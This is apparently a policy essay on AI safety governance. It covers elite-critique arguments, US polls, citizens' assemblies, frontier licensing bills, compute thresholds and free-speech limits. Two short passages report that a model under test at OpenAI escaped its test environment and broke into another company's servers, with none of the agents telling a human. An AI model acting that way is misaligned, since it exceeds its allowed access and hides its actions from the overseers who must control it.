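Cremer and Kemp borrow a definition of "elite" from the political theorist Hélène Landemore: a group that has the power to make decisions and that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. Scholars of existential risk decide little, but a random draw would be very unlikely to produce them. Most of their research took place in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given $196 million in grants on possible risks from AI, and more than $14 million to Bostrom's institute. Elon Musk had given $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute, another organisation in the field. Bostrom's institute closed in 2024, and the field has grown a good deal since, so these figures describe how the field began.

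Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the AI safety field in a 2024 article in the journal First Monday. They examined its web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other in the field, and that members carry its shared assumptions into companies, universities and policy organisations. This method is suited to studying how a community comes to agree, but it cannot show that the community is wrong. It also does not show that AI safety is unusual, because climate scientists share conferences, career paths and funders too, and most people on the left do not think less of their findings for it.

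The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in the same journal that year. They grouped transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and traced the wish to build artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most tasks) to twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that the language of safety helps companies escape accountability. But a proposal's origins are poor evidence about its merits, and their own advice is drastic. They urged researchers to build only systems with defined tasks, which can be tested. A government that enforced this would be stricter than Plan A, which lets companies keep training general models under a ceiling.

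Müller and Spielkamp accept that long-term risks are real, but they think talk of superintelligence treats one possible future as settled, leaving citizens to debate only how to manage it. They add that a focus on extinction looks neutral because nearly everyone opposes extinction, but that it pushes aside matters people disagree about, such as workers' conditions or a data centre's water use. In their view, rights suffer most, because adding up expected lives leaves no room for wrongs that no benefit can outweigh. They want rights impact assessments, studies of what AI does in particular places, and a say for the communities it affects.

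They also suggest that a focus on distant dangers suits the companies, which can fund safety research while avoiding blame for present harms. That suspicion was reasonable when safety work mostly meant research grants, but it fits poorly with proposals that would stop companies from training their next model. The distinction between present and speculative harms has also become less clear. In 2026 a model being tested at OpenAI escaped its test environment and broke into another AI company's servers, and Tang notes that none of the hundreds of agents involved tried to tell a human. People who want accountability for existing systems and people who fear future ones can both cite that case.

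### Advice, influence and power

Safety advocates' proposals can have authority even if the advocates are as narrow a group as these writers think. A bill gets its authority from the legislature that passes it, whoever wrote the first draft. Trade unions, oil companies and disability campaigners all draft bills, and few of them are representative of the public.

Cremer and Kemp anticipate the reply that scholars only advise, and answer that the advice reaches people in power. The UN secretary-general took up the idea of existential risk in a report, and a British prime minister cited Ord. Müller and Spielkamp add that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, shortly before Heinrich became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This influence matters because legislators mostly choose among options that others give them. But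 Heinrich's colleagues were free to ignore him, and the Senate's effort produced a policy roadmap rather than a binding law on frontier models, which suggests that expert advisers did not control it. The remedy for lopsided advice is better-funded advice from other people. The charge of technocracy is stronger against laws that would give binding decisions to an expert agency.

Members of a narrow group may also make the same mistakes. To support this, Cremer and Kemp cite a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the individually best ones. The theorem assumes that whenever the group is stuck on a wrong answer, someone in it can see an improvement. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the conclusion follows almost trivially from this assumption. Even without the theorem, outsiders are worth including because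 they ask questions that insiders have stopped asking.

The demand for consent is also hard to apply to safety advocates alone. A decision to leave AI unregulated binds everyone too, and a few company executives currently make most of the decisions that matter. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, and remarks that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that power was passing from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals", according to Hendrix (2026), in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*. Customers consent to a product by using it, as a defender of the companies can point out, but they don't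 thereby consent to the risk of a catastrophe, which falls equally on people who have never used a chatbot.

The left is divided over AI safety governance. The AI Now Institute dismisses people who predict AI catastrophe, but Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, two of the best-known progressives in Congress, are sponsoring a ban on superintelligence. Whatever the merits of their bill, the idea began among a few academics and is now following the ordinary route to democratic consent, with elected politicians asking their colleagues to vote on it.

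### What the polls show

Polls can help test whether fear of advanced AI is only an elite preoccupation. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026, all with different questions.

| Pollster and dates | Sample and margin of error | What it asked | Result | Democrats / Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 points | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% too quickly | 64% / 54% |
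| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 | What AI companies should do about the speed of research and development | 12% stop, 43% slow down | 68% / 41% (stop or slow) |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 | Whether companies should stop or slow powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace or go faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down | not published |
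| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 | Whether AI is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% too fast | 76% / 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% too quickly | 82% / 59% |

The majorities are large, and they cross party lines in three of the four polls that report results by party. But the results depend heavily on wording. CBS and Quinnipiac asked about stopping or slowing within about a week of each other, and their totals differ by 22 points. Quinnipiac's question included a reason ("until their safety can be evaluated") and covered only powerful systems, and either difference could explain much of the gap. Even with this more favourable wording, only 30 per cent chose to stop. The polls are much stronger evidence of support for a slower pace than for a ban.

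Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent wanted immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place. The second result is hard to interpret, since people may dislike a data centre near them without having a view on frontier models. None of these pollsters asked about the measures that critics call authoritarian, such as tracking chips or outlawing some research. Frazier (2026) argues in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls show only broadly which regulation people want, and from whom.

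The polls are therefore evidence against the charge that only an elite is worried, but they do not show consent to any particular plan. They also do not outrank elections. Donald Trump, the elected president, rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026 because, he said, "whoever wins AI, wins". Advocates who appeal to democracy have to persuade him, his successor or Congress, not just cite a majority of survey respondents. All five polls sampled only Americans, while a treaty on AI would also bind people in other countries, such as Nigeria and Indonesia.

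### A citizens' assembly and the stag hunt

Cremer and Kemp wanted deliberative assemblies to examine policies on existential risk, and ordinary citizens to approve them. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) applies the idea to the speed of AI development. Landemore teaches at Yale and thinks randomly chosen citizens should take over much of the work of elected politicians. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. They published the essay in September 2026, days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace.

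Landemore and Tang see a race between companies inside a race between the United States and China. The race with China gives American companies and officials their main argument against binding rules. Many people describe such races as prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so only a power above them both can make them stop. That reasoning leads towards world government. Landemore and Tang think the races are more like a stag hunt, a parable they take from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. It takes every hunter to bring down the stag, which will feed them all for days. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, and settles for the hare only after losing trust in the others.

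In a stag hunt, cooperation depends on how much the hunters trust one another. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare 2, and going hungry 0. With two hunters, staying for the stag is worth 4 times the chance that the other stays, so it beats leaving for the hare if that chance is above one half. With six hunters, the other five must all stay. If their decisions are independent, each hunter must be about 87 per cent sure of each of the others, because 0.87 to the fifth power is about one half. Better information about what the others are doing can give hunters that confidence without forcing anyone.

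Landemore and Tang conclude that a slowdown needs assurance rather than coercion. Assurance requires verification and a witness that all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which is a start on verification. But the labs bring in the evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust the result. For the witness, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of the labs and national governments.

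Landemore had described the machinery a month earlier, for the related purpose of writing a global constitution for AI. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes three stages, so that something exists if time runs short:

- Within months, the big AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft, region by region where views differ.
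- Participants would then debate the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it.
- Over some years, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed a global citizens' assembly. The UN would convene it, and it could ratify, change or replace the earlier text.

The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments cite, though many violate it. Landemore, Sorota and Tang had already argued for the idea in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023).

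The pace of AI development can differ from one kind of system to another. SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) records a television interview in which Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang said that translation is known to be safe and should keep accelerating, while computing power meant for less understood systems should go to safe uses instead. An assembly could sensibly decide that kind of question.

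The weakest step is the claim that nobody prefers the hare. In the invented numbers, leading alone is worth less than a shared slowdown. Suppose instead that a lone winner would get twice the value of a shared slowdown, and that a catastrophe counts as zero. Racing while the others hold back is then the better bet unless the chance of catastrophe is above one half. (If catastrophe is worse than zero, a smaller chance is enough to make racing the worse bet.) A government that thinks the danger is slight and the prize is enormous is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and a trustworthy witness would only confirm that its rivals have slowed down. Trump's remark about winning suggests that he sees it this way. So the argument works only on people who already fear superintelligence.

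Tang's own writing is also in tension with the contrast between assurance and coercion. Eight days before the joint essay, Tang wrote that voluntary pledges fail because whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead, and that breaking the deadlock takes "shared rules, not just each company's conscience". Tang's model was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer and restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Landemore expects countries that refuse to take part to face mild penalties, losing access to joint research and to favourable supplies of chips. A fairer claim would be that good assurance reduces the force a slowdown needs.

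An assembly would also have trouble serving as a witness. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are well suited to stating values, setting limits on emergency action in advance and judging afterwards whether officials kept to them. They are badly suited to diagnosing or responding to a technical incident, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. Whether a lab has secretly trained a stronger model is also a technical question, so the citizens would have to rely on experts to answer it, and Beijing and Washington would then ask who had chosen the experts. It is also unclear how random selection could work in a country whose government can punish the people selected.

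Landemore admits several problems with her first stage. The users of a few chatbots do not represent all of humanity, the models that summarise their views lean more secular and individualist than most societies, and the companies that own the models have an interest in the answer. She replies that the early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. This is a reasonable defence of an imperfect start, but it is weaker on the companies' conflict of interest, because the men who wrote those constitutions were not regulating a product they sold.

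Some on the left reject governing through citizens' assemblies. In *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's book *Politics Without Politicians*, Nwanevu (2026) writes that Landemore's proposals would disempower the politicians "but they would also, just as surely, disempower you". A global assembly of 1,000 people would give each person on Earth about one chance in eight million of a seat, and everyone else would lose the power to vote the members out. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* raises the concern that scholars attend too much to temporary panels and too little to the lasting publics, such as parties and movements, through which citizens act together.

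Experience suggests that national assemblies work best when voters make the final decision. In Ireland, 99 citizens chosen to mirror the population recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter", but his government and parliament dropped or weakened many of them. No referendum could ratify a worldwide limit on AI, so a global assembly would depend, like the French one, on governments that had not promised to follow its recommendations.

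## Licences and permissionless innovation

Even if a citizens' assembly settled how fast AI should advance, someone would still have to decide whether a company may release a particular model. Many safety advocates want companies to need approval before release, as makers of drugs and airliners do. Libertarians object to this more strongly than to almost any other proposal, because licensing reverses the presumption that people may build things without asking permission.

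### How a frontier licence would work

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the proposal that Howard attacked in 2023, came from 24 researchers, several of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It presented licensing as the strictest of several options, and one that could be excessive for the models of the time. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework*, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

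Any such rule needs a way to determine which companies it covers. All three proposals rely at least partly on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A company can estimate compute before training, when there is no model yet to test for danger. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with "some very large amount" and gave 10^26 operations as an example. The Senate bill uses the same figure. Anthropic would set the threshold at 10^25 but cover only companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, which would exempt universities and most start-ups.

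The company must then supply evidence. Anderljung and colleagues would ask for some of it before training starts, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use their models internally. A development licence might require a company to protect the model from theft and assess the risks before the training run. Under the Senate bill, the Department of Energy could demand the model's code, training data and weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anthropic would have companies publish a risk report every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. It would also give independent evaluators access to the strongest models, at least until a government agency could do the evaluations.

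The tests differ too. The 2023 design would test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, and how reliably it does what its developers and users intend. A capability would count as dangerous only if the model made harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model. The Department of Energy would offer classified tests in which teams try to break the model's safeguards as a skilled attacker would. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would look at biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up any of these dangers. Companies would seek out the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

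In the 2023 design, the decision depends on the results. A model with no severe risks goes on sale without special restrictions. If the results are inconclusive, the company watches the model closely for a period such as a year. A model that can help design vaccines but also predict which germs would evade them may go on sale only with safeguards, such as checks on customers' identity. If nobody can reduce a model's severe risks, it stays off the market, and the company should consider deleting it.

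Under the Senate bill, a company may release a model above the bill's threshold only if it takes part in the programme and hands over what the department asks for. A company that does so may release the model even if it does badly in the tests, and need not wait for the results. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* overstates the scheme by describing it as "pre-market approvals".

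Anthropic's framework is also weaker than its reputation suggests. The agency could act only on listed grounds: missing reports, an unsuitable evaluator, an evaluation with too little time or access, or a finding that a company's models pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not act on its own opinion of the risk, and in one version it would have to sue. Companies would not have to wait for approval as aircraft makers do, although Amodei compares his plan to the FAA. Only the 2023 design includes a licence in the strict sense.

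The Senate bill would fine violators at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. Under Anthropic's proposal, fines would grow with worldwide revenue and repeat offences, and the agency could seek to bar a company from releasing further models until it had corrected its violations.

The Senate bill does fairly well on who decides and when the power ends. A presidential appointee would run the programme, Congress would have to approve any change to the definition of a covered model, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill does worse on contestability because it has no appeal procedure of its own. It also gives critics reason to worry about what it could lead to. It orders the department to recommend licensing requirements within 360 days, along with continuous monitoring of AI hardware, and to develop options that include "potential nationalization".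 Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that is "certain to morph" into active regulation, though "certain" is too strong.

Amodei admits that he once thought binding rules premature. In 2023 and 2024 the dangers were too vague to write good tests for, and he feared that companies would spend nearly all their effort on requirements that turned out not to matter. He therefore backed laws that only required companies to disclose what they do. He says that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with serious implications for cybersecurity, changed the situation. He also expects that AI may one day resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than an airliner, and that governments may then need harsher rules. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, from the Institute for Security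 and Technology, points out that the evaluators in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release.

### The permission question

Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, thinks the central question in technology policy is whether inventors must get officials' approval before they release something new. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that they generally should not have to. He uses the title phrase to mean that people may try out new technologies by default, and that society deals with any problems later, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he defines as the belief that society should curtail or forbid inventions until their developers can prove they will cause no harm.

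Thierer's best example is the internet. The American government prohibited commercial use of it until 1989, and a 1982 handbook warned students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that it was illegal to send e-mail for profit or political purposes over the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor. The officials presumably meant well, but they could not have imagined search engines or online shops, and customers did not complain because people do not miss services that do not exist. Thierer concludes that regulators see the harm an invention might do much more clearly than the good that forbidding it would prevent. He adds that people learn by trial and error and usually adapt to new technology, so the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to forbid it. Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that applying this view to AI would limit the government to enforcing existing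 laws and helping the industry regulate itself.

Few supporters of precaution would accept Thierer's definition of it. Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, who wrote the white paper behind the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, define it as acting on possible future harm before anyone is fully certain, and they object to politicians who portray that as Luddism. The Rio Declaration, adopted by governments at a 1992 United Nations conference, is similarly mild. It states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures where damage might be serious or irreversible. Even a libertarian post, the Technology Liberation Front's *Does "Permissionless Innovation" Even Mean Anything?* (2017), acknowledges that there are many versions of precaution and that the two camps share no definition of harm.

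In their milder forms the principles overlap. Thierer allows restrictions when the case for them is compelling, and the Rio Declaration does not require inventors to prove that nothing can go wrong. The remaining disagreement is about how much evidence a government needs before it imposes restrictions, and whether it can fix problems later. Fixing problems later worked tolerably well for the ride-hailing and home-rental companies that Thierer defended, but it would not work for an engineered plague or an AI system that has escaped human control.

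Both camps also draw on the history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, published in the libertarian newsletter Out of Control, cites the heart drug propranolol. The agency first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. According to the newsletter, experts blame delays with this class of drugs for thousands of deaths a year. The AI Now Institute (2024), writing from the left, instead credits the agency with turning a trade full of quack remedies into a market that patients travel from abroad to use. Its strongest evidence may be the case of thalidomide, a sedative that the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve in 1960 because the safety data were poor. Her refusal spared the United States most of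 the birth defects that the drug caused in more than 10,000 babies elsewhere.

A regulator can err by delaying a good drug or by approving a bad one, and becoming stricter makes the first error more common and the second less common. Suppose that licensing delays each AI model at a cost of $10 billion in lost benefits, and that releasing a dangerous model would do $10 trillion of damage. If the tests catch half of the dangerous models, the benefits of licensing exceed its cost when more than one model in 500 is dangerous. If the tests catch only one in twenty, more than one model in 50 must be dangerous. Libertarians tend to think that danger is rare and tests are poor, and either belief greatly weakens the case for licensing. The calculation also assumes that nobody else releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

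Some supporters of regulation also worry about the quality of the tests. Biometric Update quotes Daniel Ho, of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, who calls testing before release important but "not enough" and wants companies to report harms afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues and Anthropic both propose something similar, but the Senate bill has no standing system for reporting incidents.

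### Who gains from a licence

Howard thinks licensing would be dangerous even with perfect tests. He argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore limit the public to a restricted service. Meanwhile, the few with full access can study the model, modify it and use it to build the next one, which puts them further ahead. Anyone else who wants power will try to steal the weights, bribe or blackmail the staff, or get a job at the company or the licensing agency.

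He also argues that the rules will have been unnecessary if AI stops improving, and will have handed the most powerful technology in history to a small group if it keeps improving. He would rather punish people who use AI to do harm, require users to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure, and secure places such as chemical laboratories. In his view, developing a model cannot be harmful in itself, because a model that nobody uses is only a mathematical function.

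That last claim looks weaker now. Companies use their models during testing and in their own research, and the OpenAI model that broke into another company's servers in 2026 was still being tested. Howard also overstates what the 2023 design requires. It would exempt models without severe risks, and it does not require a guarantee against every misuse. But he is right about open-weight models. If the regulator allows a model only with safeguards, the company cannot publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. Licensing would therefore probably end open release for the most capable models.

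Howard's dilemma leaves out the possibility that very powerful AI would also be dangerous in everyone's hands. He expects the well-meaning majority to use it to protect society from the rest, which may or may not be possible. He was also more confident about how much time remained than seems reasonable now. "We have time", he wrote in 2023, citing an estimate that transformative artificial general intelligence had less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI models produce most of the code at the major AI companies.

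A more common suspicion is that companies want licences to keep out competitors. Vice President JD Vance hinted at this in a speech in Paris in February 2025, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning bending regulation to serve the industry it is supposed to restrain. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same accusation.

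The economic reasoning behind the charge that licences favour established companies is sound, because evaluators, security staff and lawyers cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of its revenue on it, and a company with $100 million spends 20 per cent. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen established companies, and they wanted governments to counter this, for example by subsidising smaller firms.

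Anthropic's framework, however, would exempt that small company. Its effects on competition would fall mostly on large rivals that test less than Anthropic does, and on large companies that release open-weight models, which they cannot recall if the agency orders them to. A company's interest in a rule is a good reason to read the rule closely, but it does not show that the rule is bad. Asking for regulation also has not protected Anthropic from the government, which restricted access to its newest models in June 2026. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, published in Out of Control, the libertarian newsletter that opposes drug-style approval for AI, warns that such improvised control could be "far worse" than a formal licence.

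### Why a threshold does not stay put

A compute threshold is useful only while a given amount of compute corresponds to a given level of ability, and better algorithms and training data keep changing that relationship. If training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, and that figure falls threefold every year, it will take about 4 × 10^24 operations in three years. A law with its threshold at 10^26 would no longer cover that ability. The government could lower the threshold, which would bring many more people under the rule, or keep it and let the rule become ineffective.

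Algorithmic progress may be faster than threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly that size, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the rate between twofold and sixfold. Anson Ho re-examined the evidence in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest serious estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt frontier development. That rate implies that the compute needed halves every two months.

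The table applies Ho's figures to the same example. The chip counts assume Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip on sale since 2022, running at 40 per cent of its peak speed. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 of these chips 90 days.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Operations needed after three years | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (low end of Ho's range) | 1.3 × 10^25 | about 4,000 for 90 days |
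| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 | about 1,200 for 90 days |
| Tenfold (Ho's best guess) | 10^23 | about 32 for 90 days |
| Fiftyfold (high end of Ho's range) | 8 × 10^20 | one, for about three weeks |

If training takes 1,200 chips, regulators can inspect data centres, but if it takes 32, they would have to inspect offices. Ho himself warns against trusting any single number, since published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Small developers may also gain less than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more at larger scale. Epoch AI notes that in the paper's experiments, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern continues, the lower rows of the table are too pessimistic.

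Developers can build a capable model with less compute through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability with 3 per cent of the compute. Distillation depends on access to a stronger model, which is why Anthropic wants companies to watch for unauthorised distillation.

The largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more companies whose models are no longer the most capable. It also misses small models that perform as well as earlier leading ones. The Senate bill lets the secretary of energy propose a new definition, but Congress must pass a joint resolution before it takes effect. That makes the threshold hard to abuse, but updates would probably be too slow to keep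 up. Anthropic would have an agency review the criteria every year, and suggests a threshold based on capability if dangerous models become cheap to train. This could keep pace, but officials would have more discretion, and a company might not know until after training whether the rule applied to it.

Critics and safety advocates draw opposite conclusions from much the same facts. Howard pointed out in 2023 that people could train a model together over the internet, and that gamers owned more computing capacity than AI companies. He inferred that compute limits would fail unless governments monitored personal computers, and he considered such monitoring intolerable.

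Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, sees the same erosion as a reason to act quickly. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he writes that governments would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and might also have to monitor smaller clusters of chips. Internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, and inspectors could regularly interview AI researchers about their work. He concedes that this kind of control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, but he still considers preventing such a model far easier than containing one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

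Barnett's remedy for the moving threshold is for the government to restrict research that makes AI more capable in general. This would make the threshold last longer, but safety advocates who want a narrow rule would no longer have one. If research stays free, however, the threshold wears away and the rule must widen or lapse. Libertarians have good reason to press this problem, and neither the Senate bill nor Anthropic's framework resolves it.

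### Non-proliferation or resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should stop relying on keeping powerful AI in few hands. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they call this approach "non-proliferation" and include in it licences, export controls on chips and limits on open-weight models. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm whoever causes it. One leak or one cheap copy can defeat non-proliferation. Until then, everyone depends on the same few models, so a flaw in one affects everybody. Resilience does not depend on any one barrier. E-mail filters and web browsers, for example, stop many fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to build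 such defences.

Vitalik Buterin reached a similar position in late 2023, in his essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack and that work without a central authority or anyone deciding who deserves access. For example, better ventilation and ultraviolet light can make it harder for any germ to spread indoors, and software whose correctness a computer has proved gives hackers less to exploit. In a sequel in January 2025, however, he allowed for a central brake in case these measures were not enough. AI chips would need a signature every week from three international bodies. Buterin shares the libertarian fear of selective power, so the signature would work for all chips or for none, and no government could use it to switch off only its enemies.

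Safety advocates mostly reply that governments need both licences and defences. Anderljung and colleagues wanted companies that synthesise DNA to screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and half of Anthropic's framework concerns defences such as stockpiles and hardened infrastructure, which take years to build. A licensing threshold can provide some of that time. If a small group could afford 10^23 operations, an ability that requires 10^26 today would come within its reach in about six years if the requirement fell threefold each year, three years if it fell tenfold, and less than two if it fell sixtyfold. The delay helps only if governments use it to build defences, and a licence may make the danger feel remote enough that they do not.

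Their other reply is that some dangers favour the attacker too strongly for resilience to be enough. Amodei thinks severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyberattacks for this reason. A software company that learns of a flaw can send a fix to millions of machines within days, but improving the air in every school and office takes decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is therefore more convincing for fraud and hacking than for biological attacks. An AI system that turns against its developers is a harder case for them, although they argue that ordinary engineering precautions, such as giving a system no more access than it needs and keeping the means to shut it down, would help a great deal.

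## Licences as prior restraint on speech

In the United States, opponents of licensing can also challenge it in court. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press", and judges are more hostile to prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has made it, than to almost any other restriction. A licence to publish an AI model resembles the permits that English printers needed until 1695 if publishing the model is a form of speech, but it is ordinary regulation if publishing is more like selling a machine. The Supreme Court has never ruled on this question, and lower courts have addressed only parts of it.

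### Why judges treat a ban more harshly than a punishment

The leading case on prior restraint is Near v. Minnesota (1931). In 1927 Jay Near's *Saturday Press* accused Minneapolis officials of protecting a gangster, in articles full of abuse of Jews. A judge closed the paper under a Minnesota law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. The Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four. Under the ruling, officials could sue Near for libel afterwards, but the state could not stop him from publishing. The Court allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

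A censor who blocks words before publication does not have to persuade anyone, and nobody outside the censor's office can judge the decision because the words never appeared. After publication, the public has seen the words and a prosecutor must convince a jury that they broke the law. Prior restraint can also weaken the speaker's defence. Someone who breaks a statute can argue at trial that it is unconstitutional, but courts usually refuse to hear that defence from someone who has disobeyed an injunction.

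In June 1971 the New York Times began printing extracts from the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The government obtained a court order that stopped the paper from publishing them for about two weeks, until the Supreme Court lifted it by six votes to three. The majority agreed only on a short statement that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the ban, and each justice wrote separately. Lawyers remember Justice Potter Stewart's test, which would have allowed a ban only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion, but Mark and Scher treat his test as the standard for AI research too.

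Courts allow some licensing of speech, under conditions set in Freedman v. Maryland (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Court unanimously struck down Maryland's scheme, holding that a censor must decide quickly and must either grant the licence or go to court and prove that the law permits a ban. Until a judge rules, the censor may keep the film off the screen only for a short, fixed time. Other cases add that the law must give officials clear standards, so that they cannot refuse whatever they dislike. The Court relaxes these rules when a permit has nothing to do with what people will say. In 2002 it let Chicago require permits for large gatherings in its parks without Freedman's procedure.

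### Which parts of an AI system are speech

Research papers and a company's public statements are easy to classify as speech. In August 2026 a federal judge held that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, treats the case as a warning to officials who make flimsy claims about security. The ruling concerned retaliation against a company for its speech, so it does not decide whether the company's models are also speech.

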